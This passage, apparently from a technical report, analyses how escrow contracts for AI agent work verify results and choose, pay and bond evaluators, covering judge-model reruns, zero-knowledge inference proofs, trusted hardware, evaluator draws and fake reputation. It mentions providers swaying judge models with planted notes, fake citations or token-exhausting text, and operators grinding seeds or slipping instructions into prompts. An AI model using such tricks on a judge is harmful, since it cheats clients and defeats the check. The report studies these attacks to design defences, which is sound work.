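A third repair let the provider call the verifier itself if the evaluator didn't respond or rejected conforming work. This cut the objective cases in which conforming work had no usable receipt from seven of 11 to five. In the other five, the evaluator had approved the work but issued a faulty receipt, for example with the wrong task or an invalid signature. The payment code correctly refused the receipt, but the provider couldn't call the verifier because the evaluator had approved the work. A better rule lets the provider call the verifier after any failed check.

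*TessPay* (2026) describes an escrow that checks a record before paying. An agent submits a signed record that a task was carried out, and the contract verifies the signature and looks up the record's fingerprint on the blockchain. In *TessIndex* (2026), a group of verifiers must first agree that the actions satisfied stated rules. Both designs suit a job such as "send 50 USDC to this address", where carrying out the action is the whole task. They help much less with a price analysis, because an agent can make every required tool call and still write nonsense.

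Under ERC-8183, a developer can put the check in a hook or in the evaluator. A hook can block an approval without a valid receipt, but it can't approve anything itself, so an honest provider still goes unpaid if the evaluator doesn't respond. The alternative is to name a smart contract as the evaluator, which approves the job if the check passes. The contract's author decides who may start the check.

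### Three evaluators on the same escrow

Sun and colleagues tested how much that last decision matters. They used the unmodified ERC-8183 escrow on a local test blockchain and set four tasks, each requiring the SHA-256 hash of a different technical document. The documents ranged from 5,601 to 41,976 bytes. They calculated the correct hashes separately.

For each document, they ran seven cases before the deadline: ordinary completion, approval of a wrong hash, rejection of a right one, silence, a repeated completion, a mismatched input and a replaced submission. That made 28 cases, 12 with nonconforming work and 16 with conforming work. Another 12 cases tested what happened after the deadline. The researchers ran everything with three evaluators:

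- *Controlled by one address*: an operator sends whatever verdict it likes.
- *Objective check*: a contract recomputes the hash and compares it with the submission, but only the operator can start the check.
- *Objective check, callable by the provider*: the contract is the same, but the provider can start the check too.

| Evaluator | Nonconforming work paid | Conforming work paid | Paid after the deadline |
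|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by one address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Objective check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Objective check, callable by the provider | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The objective check ended the wrongful approvals because even a corrupt operator couldn't make it accept a wrong hash. But the operator could still decline to start the check, and conforming providers did no better than before. The eight unpaid submissions correspond to the cases where the operator rejected correct work or stayed silent.

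Once the provider could start the check, the operator could no longer withhold payment. A provider with a correct hash only had to get its own transaction processed before the refund. The code that checked whether the work conformed was identical, so auditing only that code would not have revealed the difference between eight and 16.

The researchers built the bad verdicts into the cases, so these counts aren't failure rates. Hashing is about the easiest task to check, since a contract can redo it exactly. No other users were competing to get their transactions processed on the local blockchain, but on a busy network that competition could make a provider miss the deadline.

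Checking also costs more than ordinary approval. Ethereum charges for computation in units called *gas*. An ordinary approval used 81,523 units, and the objective check used between 247,870 and 1,702,640, depending on the document. If a million units cost $3, an approval costs $0.24 and a check costs between $0.74 and $5.11.

In a second experiment, eight real models each did eight tasks, hashing one or two documents in each. All 64 tool results were correct. The researchers then replayed the answers through the escrow under four conditions. The table shows how many of the 64 answers led to payment in each condition, after the researchers tidied the answers' format.

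| Condition | Controlled by one address | Callable by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 64 | 64 |
| Evidence about the input replaced | 64 | 0 |
| Submitted hash replaced | 64 | 0 |
| Operator silent | 0 | 64 |

These tests show why a receipt must identify both the task and the result. A model had computed every answer correctly, but the operator-controlled evaluator also paid when the evidence belonged to another input or the submitted hash no longer matched the model's. The original strict format rule also made nine of the 64 correct answers unusable, so their providers would have earned nothing even with the fairest evaluator in the table.

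For subjective work, the provider can't run the check itself, because only the judge can supply the opinion it requires. An evaluator contract can at least include a rule for when the judge doesn't answer. It could turn to a backup evaluator, or pay if the program checks have passed and the judge still hasn't answered two days before expiry. The second rule is risky because it gives the provider a reason to submit text that makes the judge model run out of tokens.

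### Re-execution

No smart contract can recompute a large judge model's verdict the way it recomputes a hash. For the price analysis, the contract needs outside evidence that the evaluator ran the agreed model on the agreed text. The simplest evidence is a second run. The evaluator records the model's weights, the full prompt, the settings and the random seed. Someone else then repeats the run, and the contract pays only if that person and the evaluator sign the same verdict.

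This assumes that the second party is honest and that the same input gives the same output. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the output can vary because ordinary models round numbers as they calculate. The result can change with the GPU software, the other requests in the batch and the order of additions. A single different token can then change all the text after it.

Sun and colleagues repeated 12 requests for each of their judge models. All 96 repeats on local models agreed with the first run, while each hosted model agreed on between seven and 12 of its 12 repeats. A mismatch on a hosted model is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models can't repeat the run at all, because they don't have the weights, the hidden prompts or the seed.

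Re-execution is cheap where it works. Solberg's timings imply that running 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters takes about two seconds and costs about 0.15 cents.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets somebody verify a computation without redoing it or seeing its private inputs. For a judge model, it works like this:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that it can't later match to other weights.
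2. The parties fix the prompt and the random seed.
3. The operator runs the model and computes a proof that these weights and this prompt lead to this output.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the output.

The client has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the operator. The client also needs to know that the commitment belongs to the model it agreed to.

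Proofs for large models became much more practical in 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company prove that a particular model produced a response while keeping its weights secret. The same month, Solberg published Sable, a system for open models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives comparable figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system.

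| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion; 1,024 tokens at a time | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB |

Sable's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A 50,000-character battery report has perhaps 12,500 tokens. Solberg proved 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, which would cost about 28 cents at the same hourly rate. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Older hardware and methods can be far slower.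 In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads with only 16 tokens of context.

Before relying on one of these systems, an evaluator's operator has to check what the proof covers. Sable proves the output of an integer version of the model. That version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, so the operator has to run manipulation tests on the integer version. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. By default, FlashProve proves only the model's most likely next token. This could suit a judge model that answers with one word, but Solberg's figures for FlashProve cover texts of only 1,024 tokens, far shorter than most market reports.

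Some designs reduce the work of proving by checking only a sample of the computation. By default, FlashProve-Next, Song's proposal for ordinary commercial models, accepts a response even if the operator replaced just under half of its tokens. This default suits a customer who wants to know whether a company secretly used a cheaper model, because that would change most of the computation. It gives little protection to a verdict, which can be reversed by changing one token from "reject" to "approve". Tightening the limit to 10% multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6, but one changed token in a 500-token answer is only 0.2%, still well below the limit.

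The escrow can't easily read the larger proofs. If gas use grew as it did in the hashing experiment, just sending and hashing Sable's 134.8 MiB would take about 5.7 billion units of gas, or $17,000 at the price assumed above. In practice, someone has to check the proof elsewhere and sign the result, and the escrow depends on that signature. Solberg has built parts of a system for compressing the proof but hasn't finished it.

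### Trusted hardware

Some server processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of it, called a *measurement*, and signs a report containing the measurement. The client or a contract checks the signature and compares the measurement with the agreed evaluator's. The program can then sign the verdict, together with the hashes of the task and the report, using a key that never leaves the protected memory.

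Having the processor sign a short report takes much less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof, and the verdict is available almost as soon as the model finishes. But the client has to trust the chip's maker and design, and researchers broke several of these protections in 2026.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) showed how to forge the signed report on servers that use Intel's TDX technology. The attack uses a small circuit board, built from $159 of parts, that fits between the processor and its memory and drops selected writes. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. An attacker can start their own program and overwrite its measurement with a trusted program's. Intel's software then issues a valid report that identifies the attacker's program as the trusted one. A dishonest hosting company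 could use this to run an evaluator that approves everything while the client receives a report showing the agreed judge model.

Installing the board takes minutes, but it requires physical access to the server. Another attack, Mior, affects AMD's rival technology, SEV-SNP. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that it lets a malicious cloud host change protected memory and forge reports.

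Attackers can also exploit the connection to the server. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying a hardware report to an encrypted connection, and an attacker could defeat all of them. The client verifies a genuine server but sends its data to another machine, which could leak a confidential battery report. Receipts signed inside the protected program should be safer than verdicts that rely on the connection, as long as the signing key hasn't leaked.

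### Acceptance unless challenged

The fourth method skips verification unless somebody objects. The evaluator posts a verdict and a deposit, and the verdict becomes final if nobody challenges it within a waiting period. If somebody does, both sides present their evidence, and a rerun, a contract or a jury determines who loses a deposit.

Sun and colleagues list the conditions for this to work. At least one honest challenger must be watching, have enough money to object and be able to recognise a false verdict. The waiting period and any dispute must also end before the job expires. Suppose the report is due on day 20, evaluation takes two days, the waiting period is seven days and a dispute takes up to ten. With a one-day margin, the client should set the expiry no earlier than day 40. If nobody objects, the direct cost is small, but the provider still waits at least seven days for its money.

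The main weakness is that challengers may not earn enough to cover the cost of checking. If one verdict in 1,000 is false and rechecking each verdict costs 0.2 cents, a challenger who rechecks them all breaks even with a reward of $2 for each false one. That is feasible when the check is an automatic rerun. If a person has to spend $100 of working time on each report, the reward would have to be $100,000. A challenge can also end in a bad ruling, as many Polymarket users believed happened in the vote on Ukraine's mineral deal.

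### Correct proofs of wrong verdicts

All four methods can be used to check that the agreed judge model returned the verdict, but none can make the verdict correct. If a planted note causes the model to approve a worthless report, a rerun will probably give the same approval, a zero-knowledge proof will be valid, and trusted hardware will sign the result, because the model did process the agreed prompt, including the note.

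Sun and colleagues point out that a proof of execution shows that work meets its requirements only if the statement being proved contains the acceptance condition itself. For a sorting task, the statement can be "this list is in order and contains exactly the original items", and a valid proof of it shows that the task was done correctly. For the price analysis, the best available statement is "this model gave the analysis 8 out of 10", so a valid proof shows only that the model gave that score.

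The proof still rules out a different kind of fraud, in which the operator changes the verdict or secretly uses another model. How much it helps depends on whether fraud by the operator or manipulation of the judge is the greater risk. An operator with a weak judge model gains more from a better model or more manipulation tests than from a proof. The receipt also has to cover the entire prompt, because otherwise the operator could add its own instruction and then produce a valid proof of the resulting approval.

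The seed needs the same care, because an operator that can choose it can try different seeds and prove only a run that ends in approval. In Sable, the seed depends on a value that the client supplies.

### A 5-dollar job and a 50,000-dollar job

A check pays for itself if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. The table shows how many percentage points each check would have to take off the chance of losing the full price to pay for itself. The $1,000 for a human reviewer and the gas price are assumptions.

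| Check | Cost | 5-dollar job | 50,000-dollar job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the judge model, 4,096 tokens | $0.0015 | 0.03 | Under 0.001 |
| Sable proof, 4,096 tokens | $0.064 | 1.3 | Under 0.001 |
| Sable proof, 16,384 tokens | $0.28 | 5.5 | Under 0.001 |
| Hash of a 42-kilobyte document on the blockchain | $5.11 | Never pays | 0.01 |
| Human reviewer | $1,000 | Never pays | 2 |

Suppose the 5-dollar job is to copy ten sales figures from filings that the client has already specified by hash. The task is objective, so the client doesn't need a judge model. The best choice is an evaluator contract that the provider can call on a blockchain with low gas prices. At a hundredth of the assumed gas price, even the largest check in the experiment would cost about five cents.

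If the $5 job needs judgment, as a short product description does, a rerun is the sensible choice. The operator can use an open model with fixed settings, so the client and provider can each repeat the verdict for a fraction of a cent. A Sable proof is also meant for open models and costs over 40 times as much as a rerun, but a client without a suitable GPU can check it. A seven-day waiting period would be out of proportion for $5. Trusted hardware may be adequate if the evaluator already runs on it, but an attacker can spread the cost of an attack over all the jobs on the server and would recover $159 spent on parts after 32 jobs at $5 each.

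Suppose the client in the $50,000 job wants a study of the whole European battery market. Computing costs hardly matter at this price, so the client can combine several methods. It can put $35,000 into a job for the figures, with fixed sources and a check that the provider can call, and $15,000 into a separate job for the analysis. This arrangement alone prevents a corrupt or silent judge from withholding more than $15,000.

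For the analysis, the client can require either matching results from two companies running the same open judge model, or one run with a full proof. Payment shouldn't depend on trusted hardware alone, because a dishonest host can defeat it with $159 of parts and a few minutes with the server. The hardware can still help keep the study confidential.

The judge model may still be wrong, or the provider may have manipulated it. Paying a person $1,000 to read the analysis is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the $15,000 by at least about 6.7 percentage points. That may be realistic, given how strongly fake citations and tone affected the judge models in the tests. The client can have the analysis read during a seven-day waiting period and let the reviewer challenge the verdict before the contract pays.

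## Choosing and paying an evaluator that neither party controls

A judge model or a person still has to evaluate the price analysis in the battery report, and a provider or client that controls the choice of evaluator can pick one likely to favor it. Controlling the evaluator's income is almost as effective, because it can influence verdicts without any change to the model.

### Four ways to appoint an evaluator

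Under ERC-8183, the client chooses the evaluator. The provider's main protection is to look up the evaluator's address before committing to the job. In the reference code of Crapis and colleagues, the provider can do this before setting the price. Only the provider can set the price, and the client can't pay in the 1,000 USDC until the price is set, so the provider can effectively veto the evaluator by not setting one. This helps against an evaluator known for harsh refusals, but less against an address with no history.

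The two sides can also agree on an evaluator before the client creates the job. For example, each could list ten companies it would accept, and they could choose at random from the names on both lists. But the evaluator would still want future work, so it would have more reason to please a client that orders 200 reports a year than a provider that sells five. Agreement also doesn't protect outsiders. If one person owns both the client and the provider, that person can choose an evaluator that approves everything, and the completed jobs will improve the provider's public record.

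A platform could instead assign the evaluator and test candidates before letting them judge paid work. But the platform earns its fee only from completed jobs, so it has a reason to favour lenient evaluators.

The last option is to draw the evaluator at random from a pool whose members have each deposited money, so that nobody chooses the evaluator if the draw is fair.

### The stake-weighted draw

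One implementer in the forum thread on the draft by Crapis and colleagues built such a draw and ran it on a test network for the blockchain Base. With the refinements that the thread's participants agreed on, it works like this:

1. An evaluator deposits tokens, its *stake*, in a registry. It loses some or all of them if it misbehaves.
2. It waits 24 hours before it becomes eligible, so nobody can join the pool on the spot to catch a particular job.
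3. When a client funds a job, the contract draws an evaluator. Each one's chance is proportional to its stake.
4. If the draw lands on the provider's own address, the contract draws again and leaves out every address it has already drawn.
5. After a fixed number of redraws, such as three, the contract gives up, cancels the transaction and reports that the pool was too small.

Suppose four evaluators have staked 500, 300, 150 and 50 tokens. The contract picks a number from 1 to 1,000 at random. Numbers up to 500 select the first evaluator, and numbers from 951 to 1,000 select the last, which therefore has a 5% chance.

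The redraw in step 4 catches only conflicts that the contract can detect. If the provider has openly staked the 150 tokens, the contract will skip that address. If the provider also secretly owns the 50 tokens, removing the 150 raises the chance of drawing its hidden address from 5% to 50 in 850, or 5.9%. A contract could avoid most redraws by removing the client's and provider's known addresses before the first draw. It would then redraw only for problems that appear later, such as when an independence check finds shared funding.

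It also matters who can trigger a redraw. If the provider could object to three evaluators without giving a reason, it would get four chances to draw one it controls. With 5% of the stake in a large pool, its chance of doing so would rise from 5% to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5%.

The draw doesn't quite fit the standard, which requires the client to name the evaluator when it creates the job. A developer can solve this by naming a contract as the evaluator. That contract draws a member of the pool, waits for the member's verdict and passes it on to the escrow.

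The random number needs protection because, if the contract computes it from data that is already public, a client can work out the result in advance and delay funding the job until the result is favorable. The test deployment provides little evidence about such attacks, since the implementer gave away the tokens and the pool had only just gained its first outside evaluator.

### A provider with 5% of the stake

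Suppose a provider secretly holds 5% of the eligible stake and takes 100 jobs at 1,000 USDC each. On average, its own evaluator will be assigned to five of them. The chance of at least one such job is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and there will be between one and nine about 97% of the time.

Because this system draws the evaluator before the provider starts work, the provider can send worthless reports for only those five jobs. The provider saves 5 × 300 = 1,500 USDC in production costs, and the clients lose 5,000 USDC.

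The remedy is to draw the evaluator after the provider has submitted the report, so that the provider has to decide whether to cheat without knowing who will judge it. A worthless report then earns an average of 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 USDC, compared with 670 USDC for a sound one. Cheating on every job would pay better than honest work only if the provider held about 69% of the stake.

A provider can more easily gain a large share of the stake in a small pool. A general pool may assign a battery report to an evaluator that specialises in testing software, so a platform might set up a separate pool for market reports. If that pool holds a fifth of all the stake, a provider that puts its entire 5% there has a 25% chance of being selected for each report. The platform has to weigh this risk against the benefit of a better-qualified evaluator.

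### Reputation as a way to choose

A client could instead choose the evaluator with the best reviews. ERC-8004, the companion standard to ERC-8183, sets up public registries for this purpose on several blockchains. Xiong and colleagues collected every review up to 13 May 2026, starting from 29 January on Ethereum and 3 February on BNB Smart Chain and Base. The data covers more than 173,000 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews.

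To find reviewers with a common owner, the researchers looked up which address had sent each reviewer its first coins, then who had first funded that address, and so on back to the root. They grouped reviewers that had the same root, and also linked reviewers on different chains if the same address had funded them. The table shows how many reviewers this method flagged and what remained after removing them.

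| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Reviews without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

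Common funding is evidence of a common owner but doesn't prove it. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but an exchange that sends many customers their first coins from one ordinary wallet would create the same pattern. An innocent explanation is less likely for the largest groups, given how they behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and nearly three-quarters of those reviews gave a score of exactly 70.

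Among agents that had both flagged and other reviews, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about nine on BNB Smart Chain. The study didn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

The cost estimate doesn't depend on who owns the wallets. Even if the registry limited scores to 100, an attacker could raise an agent's average by adding perfect reviews. An agent with *n* reviews averaging *m* needs *n* × (90 − *m*) / (100 − 90) perfect reviews, rounded up, to reach 90. The median agent needs one, while an evaluator with 20 honest reviews averaging 85 needs ten, which would cost less than three cents on Base.

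Xiong and colleagues propose six repairs but have not built or tested them. The last column gives a weakness that each repair would leave for a client choosing an evaluator.

| Proposed repair | What it would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hide registrations that lead to no working agent | Choosing an empty listing | Working but dishonest evaluators |
| Fix a unit and range for each kind of score | Impossible scores | False scores within the range |
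| Use a median or trimmed average and limit each reviewer's influence | One extreme review, or hundreds from one address | A majority of false reviewers |
| Require proof of a payment or task | Reviews by strangers | Jobs that an owner buys from itself |
| Make influence more expensive as the money at risk grows | Attacks for a fraction of a cent | Attacks on jobs worth more than that cost |
| Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and cap each group | Wallets with one obvious funder | Wallets with separate funders |

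A median alone would do little on Base, where flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the reviews. Proof of payment helps more, but someone who owns the client, provider and evaluator can pay themselves. With the fees used so far, they lose only the 10 USDC platform fee on each 1,000 USDC job. Ten approved jobs cost 100 USDC and give the evaluator a record of 10,000 USDC in real payments.

Honest reviews would also be a poor guide, because providers like evaluators that approve their work and clients may like ones that get them a refund. The ERC-8183 specification suggests that a completed job can count in the evaluator's favour, which would reward approvals a second time. A better record would show how often independent checks confirmed the evaluator's verdicts. ERC-8004 includes a registry for such checks, but the researchers found no working deployment of it on the three chains.

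### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

An honestly earned reputation can also be a risk. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can build a good reputation, cheat once on a large scale and start again under a new identity. A better reputation brings in more work, so the agent has more future income to lose but also more money it could gain by cheating.

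In the model, a reputation has a level (how good the reviews are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). Together they determine *v*, the value of the work the agent handles each period. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on that value. A cheating agent takes a larger share, *θ*, and pays a fixed cost to return. The factor *β* is how much the agent values next period's income relative to this period's.

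The simplest case has no stake, a reputation that barely changes from one period to the next, and a cheater that has to start over. Honest work is then worth

*fv* + *βfv* + *β*²*fv* + … = *fv* / (1 − *β*).

Cheating is worth *θv*, plus the value of starting over and minus the cost of doing so. Those last two amounts don't depend on the old reputation. So the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

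*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

Gatta and colleagues modeled service providers and left strategic evaluators to future work, but the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of an evaluator's incentives. Suppose an evaluator earns a fee of 2% of each job's value and values next month's income at 95% of this month's. The threshold is then 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40, or 40% of the value of the month's jobs. If the evaluator's owner also controls the providers on all of this month's jobs, the evaluator can take about 99% of that value. This is above the threshold, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. If those providers win only a tenth of the jobs, the evaluator can take about 12%, including its honest fees on the rest. This is below the threshold, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

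A random draw keeps that share low, because an evaluator can't arrange to receive its own providers' jobs. Better pay also helps, since a fee of 5% raises the threshold to 1.00, which no theft can exceed.

The condition describes how the temptation to cheat changes with reputation, but it doesn't establish whether cheating is profitable at a given moment. It is also less reliable when reputations change quickly. In numerical solutions with faster updates, temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation in every part of the model. The model uses no data from real markets.

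Two other results are relevant to evaluators. Cheating is generally more attractive when an agent keeps part of its reputation afterwards, so a registry should show misconduct on the record that clients check. Agents that always stay honest put in less effort as their review scores rise, because they have less to gain, so a client that picks the top-rated evaluator may get a careless one.

A dishonest evaluator may be able to buy a reputation instead of building one. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that owners can sell, and the reviews stay with the identity after a sale. Clients should check whether an identity has recently changed owners.

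### What the fee rewards

Under the approval-only fee in Crapis and colleagues' reference contract, an evaluator earns more if it doesn't read the reports. Suppose it judges 100 battery reports, 30 of them bad, and reading each one carefully costs it 5 USDC. The table compares a careful evaluator that makes no mistakes with two that don't read anything.

| Pay rule | Reads every report | Approves everything | Rejects everything |
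|---|---|---|---|
| 20 USDC per approval | 900 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 20 USDC per verdict | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 USDC per verdict, one in five rechecked, 100 USDC deducted for each error found | 1,500 | 1,400 | 600 |

A flat fee removes the reward for approving, but the evaluator still earns more by skipping the reading. It also has no financial reason to prefer either verdict, so a small bribe from either side could decide the outcome. Only the third rule makes careful work the most profitable choice, and the deduction has to grow if bad reports become rarer. If only ten of the 100 reports were bad, approving everything would earn 1,800 USDC, and the deduction would have to exceed 250 USDC to make careful reading more profitable.

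A client that pays a flat fee directly can switch evaluators after an unwelcome verdict. Paying evaluators from a common pool makes their income depend less on any single verdict. Under ERC-8183, the contract that draws the evaluator can also receive the approval fees and share them equally among, say, 100 members with similar workloads. An approval that used to earn a member 20 USDC then adds only 0.20 USDC to its income.

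The members as a group would still earn more if they all approved more often. A hook can remove this incentive by collecting the 20 USDC when the client funds the job and paying the evaluator after either verdict. The client would then pay for the evaluation even if it got its 1,000 USDC back. The hook also needs a separate way to return the fee if the evaluator never answers, because ERC-8183 refunds expired jobs without calling the hook.

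### The audit trial in Gujarat

A large field experiment tested several of these changes together, with human auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test another arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

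The old system had strict formal rules. Auditors needed technical degrees and regular recertification, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

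The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- *Random assignment*: the factory had to use the auditor it was given.
- *Central payment*: the auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a common fund.
- *Back-checks*: engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- *Accuracy pay*: in the second year, the more accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

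Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at factories in both groups. The figures for particles in smoke show how auditors had been cheating under the old system. Where factories hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 73% of these factories were just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Under the new scheme, auditors placed 39% of factories in that range, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

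Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme don't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new scheme than at those under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at factories under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

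Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new scheme got the whole package. There is some evidence that accuracy pay mattered, since reported pollution jumped when it began but stayed flat at the other factories. However, the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, for instance, higher pay could go to auditors who still take bribes.

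### What carries over to software evaluators

The most useful finding for evaluators is that the same firms behaved differently under different rules. Choosing reputable operators may therefore achieve little if their income still depends on pleasing one side. A low audit price was also a warning sign. A client can likewise compare an evaluator's price with the estimated cost of the agreed model runs and human checks. If the evaluator charges less than that, it may be skipping some of them.

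The formula for accuracy pay averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the colleges', so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low. An evaluator's pay should not work this way, because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals harm different people. It should depend on the number of each separately.

The conflict of interest also differs from the one in Gujarat, where the factory being inspected chose the auditor, which encouraged false passes. Under ERC-8183, the buyer chooses the evaluator, which encourages refusals, while the fee encourages approvals. These pressures don't reliably cancel out, because one buyer may offer an evaluator hundreds of future jobs and another only one.

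The trial relied on institutions that an open pool lacks. The regulator knew the few dozen certified audit firms and could ban them, and it could have a factory's electricity cut off. An evaluator on a blockchain can return under a new address, so it needs to have something at stake that it would lose even if it changed its address. The colleges could also repeat a measurement with the same instruments, whereas two honest experts may disagree about a price analysis. Paying evaluators for accuracy is therefore easier for the sales figures than for the analysis.

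Finally, incentives affect the operator, not the judge model. Better pay may persuade the operator to buy a stronger model, test it and have a person review doubtful cases, but it won't stop a planted note or fake citation from misleading the model. Random assignment doesn't prevent this either. If all 100 evaluators in the pool use the same model and prompt, a provider needs to find only one report that fools the model, whichever evaluator is drawn.

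## Setting bonds and panel sizes

A client can ask each evaluator for a *bond*, money that the evaluator deposits and loses if somebody shows misconduct. It can also appoint a *panel* of several evaluators, whose votes are combined into one verdict by a fixed rule. A bond raises the price of a bribe, and with a panel an attacker has to win over more than one evaluator. The right size for each depends on how often false votes are punished and how often evaluators make the same mistake, both of which are hard to measure.

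### The bond that makes a bribe unprofitable

Suppose the client orders a larger battery study for 10,000 USDC and appoints five evaluators, three of whom must approve it. A provider with a worthless study needs to buy three votes. Without a bond, an evaluator that sells its vote risks only its future work. Sun and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a new identity has almost no future work to lose, so the price of its vote can stay low however much money is in escrow.

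Their formula for the bond uses four quantities:

- *g*, the attacker's gain from a wrongful approval
- *t*, the number of approvals needed
- *b*, the bond each evaluator deposits
- *q*, the chance that a false approval costs the evaluator its bond

An evaluator that sells its vote expects to lose *qb*, so it won't accept a smaller bribe. Buying *t* votes therefore costs at least *tqb*. The attack loses money if *tqb* > *g*, which means

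*b* > *g* / (*tq*).

If the provider gains the full 10,000 USDC and half of all false votes get punished, the bond must exceed 10,000 / (3 × 0.5), or about 6,667 USDC. At that level, each corrupt evaluator expects to lose about 3,333 USDC, so three bribes cost as much as the study pays. All five evaluators must deposit the bond, because the client doesn't know which of them the provider will approach. That locks up about 33,333 USDC for a 10,000 USDC job.

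The result also holds for panels drawn at random and for a provider that secretly owns some of the evaluators, since the provider would itself lose their bonds.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula assumes that evaluators care only about their expected income and that honest ones reject bad work. It also depends on how the contract handles the bonds:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Result |
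|---|---|---|
| Each job has its own bond | One bond covers ten jobs at once | The evaluator sells ten votes and loses one bond |
| Lost bonds leave the attacker's hands | Half goes to whoever reports the fraud, and the evaluator reports itself from a second address | The bond deters only half as much |
| Punishment comes in time | The evaluator withdraws its bond before anyone checks the vote | *q* is zero |
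| Punishment doesn't depend on the outcome of the vote | The contract punishes only the losing side | A successful attack costs the attacker nothing |
| A false approval earns nothing extra | The contract pays a fee only for approvals | The bond has to be larger |

The last failure applies to the ERC-8183 reference code. If each evaluator earns *f* more for approving than for rejecting, the expected loss from a false approval falls to *qb* − *f*, and the condition becomes *b* > (*g*/*t* + *f*) / *q*. With an approval fee of 200 USDC per evaluator, the minimum bond rises from 6,667 to 7,067 USDC.

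A client can also recover 10,000 USDC by bribing evaluators to reject a sound study. Sun and colleagues derived the formula for false approvals, but it also applies to false rejections if the contract punishes both errors equally often. The client then needs enough votes to block an approval, which is 6 − *t* on a panel of five where approval takes *t* votes.

| Approvals needed, of five | Bond against a corrupt provider | Votes that block approval | Bond against a corrupt client |
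|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,667 | 3 | 6,667 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

Requiring unanimous approval makes it harder to buy a wrongful approval but easier to buy a wrongful refusal, because a single evaluator can block approval. An evaluator can also block approval by not responding, so the contract has to penalize silence too. If evaluators lose money only for false approvals, a risk-averse one can protect its bond by rejecting everything.

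### When nobody can prove that a vote was false

A value of 0.5 for *q* may be realistic for the sales figures, because anyone can open the saved filing and show that the approval was wrong because the number isn't there. If three evaluators call the price analysis adequate and two call it poor, the three may have taken bribes or may have liked it. The disagreement doesn't prove misconduct, and Sun and colleagues warn that subjective tasks may lack the evidence for any *q* above zero.

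As *q* falls, the bond grows without limit. The next table keeps the gain at 10,000 USDC and the number of approvals at three. It assumes that evaluators could earn 10% a year on their money elsewhere and that each job locks up the bond for 30 days.

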